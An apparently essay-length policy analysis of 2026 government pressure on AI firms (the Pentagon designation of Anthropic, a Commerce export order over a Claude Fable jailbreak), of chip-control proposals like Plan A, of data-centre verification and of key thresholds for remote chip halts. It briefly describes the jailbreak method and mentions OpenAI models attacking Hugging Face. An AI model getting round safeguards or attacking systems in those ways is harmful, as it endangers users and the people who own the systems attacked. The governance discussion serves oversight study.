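After Lin's final ruling, the Pentagon's Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement had a legal basis, because the case before Lin never covered the designation under the 2018 law.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department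 had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Government measure | What it did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful retaliation in August |
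| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Banned military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Excluded Claude from the department's systems, including as a subcontractor's product | D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April and upheld it in September |

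The two courts reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models, while the majority in Washington thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The difference matters for every proposal that relies on judges to control an AI regulator, because a right of appeal gives much less protection if the judges accept whatever the official says about national security.

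Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the decision, arguing that it gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and adds that contractors now face more uncertainty. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request when he wrote on 20 November. The government said it would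 appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable

While both cases were under way, a different department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The White House called at about 1 p.m. on 12 June and demanded that the company disable them within about 90 minutes, according to reports cited in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. At 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived with an export-control order suspending access by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees and people in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

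An export order can cover people inside the United States because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for missile designs but fits the danger here poorly. The order covered a Canadian engineer who worked on Claude's safeguards, but not an American criminal who wanted to break into a hospital's computers.

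Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could make Fable help with hacking, but it had received only spoken evidence of this. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said its own staff, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that worked broadly.

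Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check how serious the danger was. Keeping the evidence from the public may have been justified, but officials could still have shown it to Anthropic.

Commerce relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in negotiations and of the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for testing models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable became widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only to a group of American organisations that the federal government had approved,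 according to the Associated Press in Newsday. The government therefore gained a say over who could use Anthropic's most powerful model through negotiation, without a licensing law.

The restriction ended through negotiation rather than a court ruling. Had Anthropic sued, the courts might have helped it less than they did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce's export controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts officials' decisions from the general law that lets judges set aside arbitrary agency actions. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but retaliation is hard to prove from a letter that gives no reasons.

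The episode does show that an emergency power can be useful. Officials stopped a model within hours, and because the order was reversible, they were able to release it again within three weeks. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as they feared, a slower procedure could have let attackers break into many systems first. The general fear had some basis, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later.

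Officials also had almost unchecked discretion. They did not have to publish their evidence, meet a stated standard or decide by a deadline. Anthropic argued that consistently recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

There is no good evidence that officials singled out Anthropic for political reasons. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a wider worry about hacking. But the government only made a request of OpenAI, whereas it gave an order to Anthropic, which was suing the administration at the time. If the government had published a standard and a short written explanation, outsiders could have judged whether the difference was fair.

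### Pressure by purchase, subpoena and request

Officials can also use less dramatic methods, such as purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truthfulness and neutrality. Neutral models should not favour what the order called ideological dogmas, and its main example was diversity, equity and inclusion. Contracts must let the government charge a supplier for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke the rules.

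The order applied only to government purchases, and a government may reasonably want accurate software. But "neutral" has no agreed test, and training a frontier model is so expensive that a company may prefer to make one version acceptable to officials and sell it to everyone. The order would affect the public less if companies could cheaply adjust a model for government use. This is possible, at least for a large company, since Anthropic already had a separate version of Claude for national security customers.

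Also in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly placed Trump last when a user asked them to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records about how the companies built and adjusted their systems, and suggested that the answers might break Missouri's law against deceiving consumers. The Verge pointed out that Microsoft's chatbot had refused to rank the presidents. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, which makes a fraud case weak, but a company has to pay lawyers to answer the demand even if the case would fail.

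Courts sometimes stop such investigations. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the Texas attorney general, who had demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal group that criticised Elon Musk's social network. The judges treated the demand itself as probable retaliation, so the group did not have to wait for a penalty before suing.

In the most recent case, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but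 said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks.

It is normal to keep a dangerous flaw secret until engineers can fix it. But the National Security Agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting America's, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay secret and unfixed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The agency has used informal pressure before. In 1977 one of its employees warned an association of engineers that presenting new cryptography research at international meetings might break arms-export rules. The Stanford researcher Martin Hellman presented his work anyway, but he did not have billions of dollars of business that depended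 on the government's goodwill.

### How officials can punish a company without a regulator

Broad security laws give officials many possible grounds for action. Congress wrote the 2010 law with foreign spies and counterfeit components in mind, but did not name them in the definition, so Michael could try to argue that the word "subvert" covered a contract dispute. The export rules are even broader. On national security matters, officials can also often keep the evidence secret and ask judges to defer to them.

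Through contracts, the threat also reaches companies that have no dispute with the government. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts after the February announcements, and one partner switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin pointed out that the department could enforce even Hegseth's illegal order by not renewing the contracts of firms that ignored it. Those firms would have trouble proving why they had lost the work.

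The courts acted quickly by their own standards, but slowly for a business. Lin's first injunction took less than a month and her final ruling six months. The Pentagon's chief information officer had given staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and that deadline passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. A smaller developer might earn $50 million a month, 40% of it from customers who also sell to the military. If those customers left at once and returned after six months, the developer would lose $120 million in revenue even if it won its case. Many start-ups would run out of money before the case ended, and their investors know this when they advise them whether to refuse a demand.

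Anthropic could afford to fight, so its survival is poor evidence of what would happen to other companies. Companies that quietly agreed to a demand would not appear in any court record, so it is impossible to say how common this pressure is.

### Limit the government, or give it a clearer law?

Cato's writers oppose a presumption that AI needs new controls, but the institute supported Anthropic in court. It joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) explains Cato's concern. He argues that politicians have moved quickly to restrict AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. Because that power can threaten constitutionally protected speech, he thinks limits on the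 government are just as urgent.

The events of 2026 support him on the danger. They give less support to the conclusion that Congress should therefore leave AI alone, because officials did all of this without an AI law. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion in its June statement, which said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic wants to keep selling its models, so it benefits from a process that makes blocking them harder, though its rivals would too.

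A clear law helps, but only if judges enforce it. Lin could strike down the designation made under the 2010 law partly because Congress had listed the steps Hegseth had to follow, and she could check that he had skipped some. Lutnick's letter gave a judge much less to check. But the list did not stop Hegseth from making that designation, and the D.C. Circuit's majority upheld the one made under the 2018 law.

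Cato's and Anthropic's positions are compatible if a new law replaces the looser powers, as the FRONTIER Act would for orders based on catastrophic risk. Londono's objection becomes stronger if Congress adds a licensing agency and leaves the supply chain and export powers unchanged.

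## Controls on AI chips, and keys that no one party holds

The Commerce Department could take Claude Fable offline in June only because Anthropic obeyed a letter. Controls on chips would depend less on obedience. Officials who know where every large group of AI chips is can send inspectors. With a remote halt, a technical means of stopping chips from a distance, they wouldn't need to send anyone. People who distrust governments have good reason to examine a remote halt closely, and to ask whether anyone can build one that no single government controls.

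### Why chips are a point of control

Chips are easier to control than software because developers can't simply copy them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, because nobody can build frontier AI without it. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in America and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories in Taiwan, the United States and China make them. Most of the chips go into data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that such data centres hold about 99% of the world's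 compute useful for AI progress.

Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and personal computers. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. One such chip, the H100, costs about $40,000, so a rule covering these chips need not affect laptops.

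The falling costs that Hanson described will erode this advantage. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. So chip controls are least intrusive today, and a government that relies on them for decades will be tempted to extend them to universities and offices.

### What Plan A would require

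The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed proposal so far. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to see whether the other is cheating.

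The two governments would first trace existing chips using sales records and power use. Alexander reports the project's estimate that they could find about 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. The chips they found would then go into licensed data centres that the other government can audit. New monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

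| Part of Plan A | What it lets officials do | How they could abuse it | What would limit the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered chip factories and buyers | See who owns chips; refuse a resale | Keep chips from a critic's company | Published conditions, the same for every buyer |
| Inspected data centres | Enter; demand strong defences against hackers | Harass a company with endless inspections | A fixed schedule and a fixed list of subjects |
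| Proof of what code runs | Check that a developer runs the program it declared | Read users' conversations | Checks that return only a yes or no |
| Remote halt | Stop chips in another country | Blackmail that country | Fear of retaliation |
| Ban on new open-weight models | Stop large companies from publishing weights | Leave people dependent on services the state can watch | Open algorithms and many competing companies |

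Plan A also includes measures meant to spread power. Companies would have to publish their research, so that any firm with enough compute could build a comparable model. Other countries would receive a share of compute for joining, and a common ceiling on capabilities would stop anyone from getting far ahead. The project predicts that by 2035 these measures would produce about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

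The publication rule goes much further than any disclosure law. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by a researcher at the testing group METR, explains that the public could see nearly everything an AI company's researchers see and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay off limits, even to the company's own researchers. Without such a rule, METR had to justify each question in advance and let the companies redact the answers when it assessed the risks at four AI companies. For months, only a handful of its staff could discuss all the evidence.

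People who fear the state have a reason to prefer publication to secret audits. Kokotajlo argues that if only the government can see how a company trains its models, the president might order the company to make them loyal to him without anyone else knowing. When 80,000 Hours asked whether publication would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said it would not, and suggested that a congressional committee or the Supreme Court should also oversee the president's decisions about AI.

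Kokotajlo put the Plan A team's estimates of the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a range of 3 to 15%, plus the project's own estimate that an agreement would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. His objection is fair, but parts of the plan don't need China's cooperation. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), thinks the president could probably already use the Defense Production Act to make American companies report their chips to a national registry.

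Marsh would also prepare equipment that lets a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. Officials could then stop training without shutting down the services that customers use, and companies would fight the rule less. But the equipment would run only models on an approved list, so whoever writes the list decides which models anyone may run. This would amount to pre-release approval enforced by hardware, and companies would have no official letter to contest in court. Writing in December 2025, before Hegseth's designation and the June export order, Marsh admitted that a more expert federal government might try to take control of the AI industry, but he considered this a minor drawback because America was still fairly resistant to coups.

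### Paperwork and surveillance

Many readers called Plan A Orwellian. Alexander, who wrote some of its text, answered by comparing it to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make Xanax register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies must prove that they can keep it safe, and every sale goes into a database that doctors across the state can read. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply costs about $14, and nobody thinks the rules have turned America into a police state.

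Alexander concludes that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. A footnote lists the three estimates behind this: his own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th), and Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). His conclusion is well above his own estimate, and the three estimates differ even on how heavily the government regulates the industry today.

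The percentiles measure the burden on companies, which can be heavy even when their customers stay free. A government can also read everybody's messages without requiring much paperwork from companies. The comparison with medicine is less reassuring for another reason, which is that the prescription database is surveillance of patients. People tolerate it because it covers only a few drugs, but they may come to use AI for most of what they do at work and much of what they do at home.

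A critic who advised the US government on chip export controls objects to comparing AI chips with uranium. Uranium has two main uses in bulk, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and dangerous uses look much like them from outside. The critic spent months looking for a way to identify only the excessively risky uses while keeping nearly all others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Strict controls would therefore have to intrude on everyone, and at a time when democracies are weakening, a ruler could use them to stay in power permanently.

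The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Alexander's comparison works for rules about who owns chips and where they are, which reveal almost nothing about how the chips are used. The critic accepts some of these rules, including export controls and identity checks on buyers, but objects to checks on what the chips are computing. Plan A includes both kinds of control.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) gives figures for the second kind. Plan A would let governments tap the optical cables in data centres and read the traffic as plain text. It also promises consumers "zero data retention", meaning AI companies keep no record of their conversations. But the full promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). A weaker, probabilistic version covers up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could run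 with no such protection. At those limits, about a millionth of the computing power would carry the full guarantee. The critique adds that nobody has a way to punish a government for dropping the promise to its citizens, although each country can punish the other for leaving the agreement.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, accused the AI Futures Project of handing the state the structures needed for deep repression. The project's main defence, in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), is that the US government can already see inside data centres whenever it wants and commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act. The project also argues that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government already can. Alexander adds that companies monitor conversations too. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a Canadian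 user's violent messages, months before that user killed eight people.

This defence overlooks a company's power to refuse. A government that has to ask a company for records gives it a chance to say no, tell a newspaper or go to court, and Anthropic did all of these in 2026, whereas officials with a working cable don't have to ask. But Plan A doesn't seem to need the cable's worst uses. In the comments below the critique, Kokotajlo wrote that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, a government that insisted on the ban and the tighter limits on private use would owe its citizens another explanation for them.

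### The parts a government might leave out

The ban on open-weight models would start after 2030. Nobody would search computers for existing models, but large companies could no longer publish new ones. The ban targets weights because anyone who has them can train away a model's refusals with little compute, while building an equivalent model from published research takes an enormous amount. Alexander suspects that the ban would change little by then, since companies that now give away models costing $100 million may not give away models costing $10 billion.

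Losing open weights would still remove a protection against the state. With open weights, a medium-sized company can run a model on its own servers, where neither the developer nor a government listening in can see its questions. Most people don't run their own models, but most don't use strong encryption either, and they benefit from being able to switch to it if they become a target. The project replies that published research lets outsiders check a model for hidden loyalties better than weights would, because weights are unreadable numbers. Some researchers who read that reply disagreed, because many current techniques for examining a model need its weights.

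Alexander's larger worry is that a less idealistic government could pass the open-weight ban without requiring open algorithms. The risk is serious because security agencies would like the ban, and companies that sell access to closed models might too, but those companies would lose their most valuable secrets if the law made them publish their research. One commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that this problem defeats any such plan, because anyone strong enough to carry out a plan that spreads power can carry out a nearly identical one that doesn't, and gains by doing so. Kokotajlo answered that several governments, some of them democratic, are much less dangerous together than one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why those governments would keep the clauses that protect everyone else.

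A legislature could write the ban so that it lapses automatically if companies stop publishing their research or the smaller countries stop receiving compute. Governments could still repeal that provision, but they would have to do so openly.

### Checking a data centre without reading its secrets

Checking computation without surveillance is partly an engineering problem, and engineers have made progress on it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two existing techniques. Attestation lets an outsider verify that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed area of the chip and lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Both require trust in the chip's maker, which is a problem between governments because Beijing has no reason to trust what an Nvidia chip reports.

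More recent designs avoid this. They rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone with the original can recompute the fingerprint, and changing a single letter changes it completely, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the original. The design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* works roughly like this:

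1. Devices on the data centre's cables compute hashes of the traffic, sign them and pass them to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed computer.
3. The sealed computer confirms that the data match the hashes and repeats the calculations.
4. It releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, and nothing else.

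Random checks catch large violations with few samples. If 1% of the records come from forbidden training, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. A cheater can't swap the data afterwards because the hashes would no longer match. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every wire between the data centre and the outside world, so that nothing leaves without a fingerprint. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else, might later replace the sealed computer.

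Nobody has run such a system at the scale a treaty would need. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that repeats calculations, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that researchers mostly agree on a minimal version but are still finalising the papers on the overall architecture. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks states can feasibly verify some kinds of agreement, but expects severe political trouble over AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which no army will open to its enemy's inspectors.

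These designs weaken the critic's conclusion that probably no method exists, because a verifier can plausibly learn whether a data centre is training a new model without reading anyone's messages. But the critic wanted a way to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, which is harder. To tell whether a biologist is designing a vaccine or a weapon, someone or something has to read the conversation.

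The designs also leave citizens exposed to their own governments. They keep American and Chinese inspectors from seeing the other country's data, but the operator has to store the original traffic until the verifier can no longer challenge it, and the operator's own government can demand whatever is stored. This rules out zero data retention, though a shorter challenge period would reduce the exposure. If the verifier had to issue every challenge within a day, the operator could delete the data the next morning. The agreed format matters too, because a machine that can report whether a record shows training could also report whether it mentions the president. Changing the permitted questions should require as many consents as stopping the chips does.

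### An off switch in a rival's hands

Plan A would let the United States and China each halt the other's AI chips remotely. Kokotajlo describes American chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips that need one from the United States. Until that technology is ready, the plan would accept cruder switches. Governments that distrust electronic controls could instead build new data centres where the rival's troops could seize them without attacking the other country's homeland. The United States would build in Mongolia, and China would build in Canada.

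The plan is meant to prevent the sudden jump that Barnett feared at the end of a pause. Kokotajlo says that a country one year from superintelligence when it stopped in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have many more chips. So the plan would let each side destroy or disable the chips the other has built since the deal. A side that did this would expect to lose its own new chips in return, which is supposed to deter either side from doing it over a trade dispute.

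Tom Davidson, another critic of the plan, doubts that any country would halt its rival's chips, because it would give up a large part of its own economy by doing so. A country under nuclear attack, by contrast, has little left to lose by striking back. A cheater might therefore bet that its rival won't respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a similar weakness in the warning signs. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but governments would have to rely on quarrelling experts to tell them that a training run has become too dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also start a mutual shutdown on purpose, because it would suffer less.

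Another question in the critique is what happens before anyone uses the switch. In the scenario, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. Governments would probably want one before giving a rival this much power over their economies.

Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. If the agreement broke down, the countries would need years to build more data centres, so there would be less need for a switch. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but his main objection is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better algorithms would also make a few hundred chips dangerous sooner, so the case for inspecting everyone would arise sooner too.

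The rival's switch checks a foreign government that cheats on the agreement, but however well it works, it does little for the citizens of either country. Their own government could keep to the agreement and still use its permitted AI to spy on the opposition. This is what Krier meant when he said that the verification would detect defection but not prevent abuse.

### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin proposed a different switch in January 2025, as a fallback in case making people liable for the harm their AI does isn't enough. He wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, so that people could prepare. He called this a soft pause because some computing would continue.

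Every industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted component with a timer. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each publish a signed message. The component would check the three signatures and let the chip run for another week. If any signature were missing, the chip would stop.

The message would be the same for every chip. It wouldn't contain a serial number or an owner's name, so the three bodies could only let all the chips run or let them all stop. Buterin contrasts this with a legal order to shut down, from which a government can easily exempt its army. The rule also answers a complaint about Lutnick's June order, which stopped two models from one company. An official with a grudge against a company couldn't stop its chips without stopping his friends' chips too.

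Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. That seems optimistic, since phones and laptops already go online many times a day.

The all-or-nothing rule binds only chips that contain the component, so a government could secretly order a batch without it, and inspectors would have to open randomly chosen chips to find out. Older chips are a larger problem. If a pause stopped 98.5% of the world's AI compute and one government had hidden chips worth 1% of the original total, that government would own two-thirds of what was still running. A soft pause is therefore safe only after a reliable count of the chips, and it gives every government a new reason to hide some.

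### How many keys?

A shared key works only if a set number of separate parties consent. Adi Shamir published a simple way to make one in 1979. To require three holders, the key's maker picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on it. Any three holders can combine their points to work out the parabola and find the secret, but two holders learn nothing about it because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points.

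The harder choice is how many consents to require. Suppose five bodies hold keys that can halt the chips. Each has a 10% chance of being under the control of someone who wants an improper halt, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing when a halt is needed. The numbers are invented, and for now assume that the five are independent. If any three can order a halt, the chance of abuse is the chance that at least three are captured:

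10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

A needed halt fails if at least three refuse, and the same calculation with 20% in place of 10% gives 5.8%.

| Consents needed to halt | Chance of abuse | Chance that a needed halt fails | Same rule, as signatures needed to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 5 of 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 4 of 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 3 of 5 |
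| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% | 2 of 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 1 of 5 |
| One holder alone | 10% | 20% | One holder alone |

Requiring three of five key holders to agree makes both abuse and failure less likely than with a single holder, which is unusual for a check on power. Requiring all five almost eliminates abuse, but the switch then fails two times out of three.

The best threshold depends on which error is worse. Suppose, for simplicity, that opportunities for abuse are as common as situations that need a halt. Requiring four consents instead of three is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks an improper halt is more than 25 times as bad as a missed one. Requiring two instead of three is worthwhile for someone who thinks a missed halt is about one and a half times as bad as an improper one. People who fear extinction more than tyranny might therefore reasonably want two of five,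 and it is hard to find a plausible view that favours requiring all five.

The chance of abuse is much higher if the holders can fail together. If there is a 5% chance that one event captures all five, the chance of abuse with a three-of-five key rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Raising the threshold no longer helps much, because the 5% remains even if all five must agree. Five agencies whose heads all answer to the same president offer little more protection than a single holder. Five bodies in different countries are better, but a flaw in the chips' locks or a bribed engineer at the only factory would still defeat them all. Designers of a shared key should therefore put more effort into making the holders different from one another than into adding a sixth.

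The holders might also all refuse for the same reason, such as the economic damage from a halt. A 5% chance of this would raise the failure rate of a three-of-five rule from 5.8% to about 10.5%.

### Keys that stop chips and keys that keep them running

The table's last column shows that the two kinds of key are interchangeable in theory. If chips need three of five signatures to run, any three holders can stop them by withholding theirs. If chips need all five, any one holder can stop them. Buterin's three-of-three rule therefore makes a halt very easy. With the same invented probabilities, a needed halt would fail 0.8% of the time, when all three bodies wrongly kept signing. But there would also be a 27% chance that at least one body was captured and could stop almost all the industrial AI in the world.

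Since nobody can direct this halt at a single company, a captured body would gain less from it than from a switch that could target one. But it could still blackmail others by refusing to sign until it got its way, and it would have enormous leverage if hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI. Requiring two of the three signatures would cut the chance of an improper halt to 2.8% and raise the chance that a halt fails to about 10%. That is probably the better rule once the economy relies on the chips.

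If the key holders don't or can't act, chips with a stop key keep running, while chips that need signatures stop. A cyberattack on the signing bodies, or a quarrel over their budgets, could therefore shut down data centres that were doing no harm. The bodies could prevent this by publishing several weeks of signatures in advance, but then they couldn't stop the chips until those signatures ran out. Even a weekly signature may leave a dangerous system running for seven days, so a government that feared a fast-moving loss of control would also want something quicker.

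The difference matters most in a coup. Suppose a ruler is using AI to seize power. If it takes three of five keyholders to stop his chips, he can keep the chips running by arresting three of them. If the chips instead need signatures from three of the five to keep running, arresting the holders isn't enough. He must make at least three of them sign every week, which he may be unable to do if most live abroad. A key that keeps chips running therefore protects better against a ruler who wants to use AI, while a stop key protects better against one who wants to deprive everyone else of it.

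## Legal limits and divided authority

A ruler willing to arrest keyholders would ignore a statute too. But the officials who acted against Anthropic in 2026 all claimed that some law allowed it, and judges could compare the claims they reviewed with what Congress had written. The wording of an AI law therefore matters a great deal for restraining officials like these. Drafters can imagine the person they would least like to see in charge and ask what each clause would let that person do.

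### A short list of dangers

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin advised keeping the concept of AI safety minimal. He compared it to the United Nations, which he described as intentionally weak. He thought fewer countries would have accepted the UN if it had also tried to resolve a range of human rights concerns. An AI regulator could win wider support by preventing catastrophes and staying out of the culture war. Shortly before the interview, Google's Gemini model had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as ethnically diverse, and Buterin thought the controversy had probably turned many people against the whole idea of AI safety.

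A law could follow this advice by setting a closed list of dangers, as in Kelly's plan, and banning officials from using any safety power because of the opinions a model expresses. This would stop them from punishing critics or gradually moving into censorship. These limits would not delay action against a listed danger, but officials would have to wait for Congress to add a new one. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to *Radical Optionality*.

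Officials can also stretch the meaning of the words on a list. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations, and in 2006 it specified that the records had to be relevant to such an investigation. Within months, a secret court agreed that the phone records of nearly everyone in America were relevant. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized collecting them. A list of AI dangers is therefore safer if it describes events that outsiders can check, such as a model breaking into a computer without permission, and if courts interpret it in public.

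Buterin doubted that lines could be drawn as clearly for AI as for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is less than 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for bombs. AI has no such measure, because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can also find and exploit one. Inspections with a narrow mandate can still be used for other purposes. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications, as the press revealed in 1999.

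Buterin's most definite suggestion was to exempt models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. The advantages of open models, such as keeping your data private and knowing that nobody can withdraw or change the model, mostly apply to models small enough to run yourself. An exemption would preserve these advantages, give officials no excuse to search homes for software, and let hobbyists know they are exempt without having to hire a lawyer. But it would cover more dangerous models every year. If Hanson is right that costs fall about tenfold a year, work that needs $200,000 of equipment today will run on a $2,000 laptop in two years. Buterin accepts that controls on the largest models only gain time.

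Thresholds fixed in a statute are hard to abuse but quickly go out of date. *Radical Optionality* gives the example of the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The essay therefore proposes letting a regulator update the definition of a covered model. To limit abuse, a legislature could require that any new threshold apply to every developer and only to models released after the change.

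### Powers that expire

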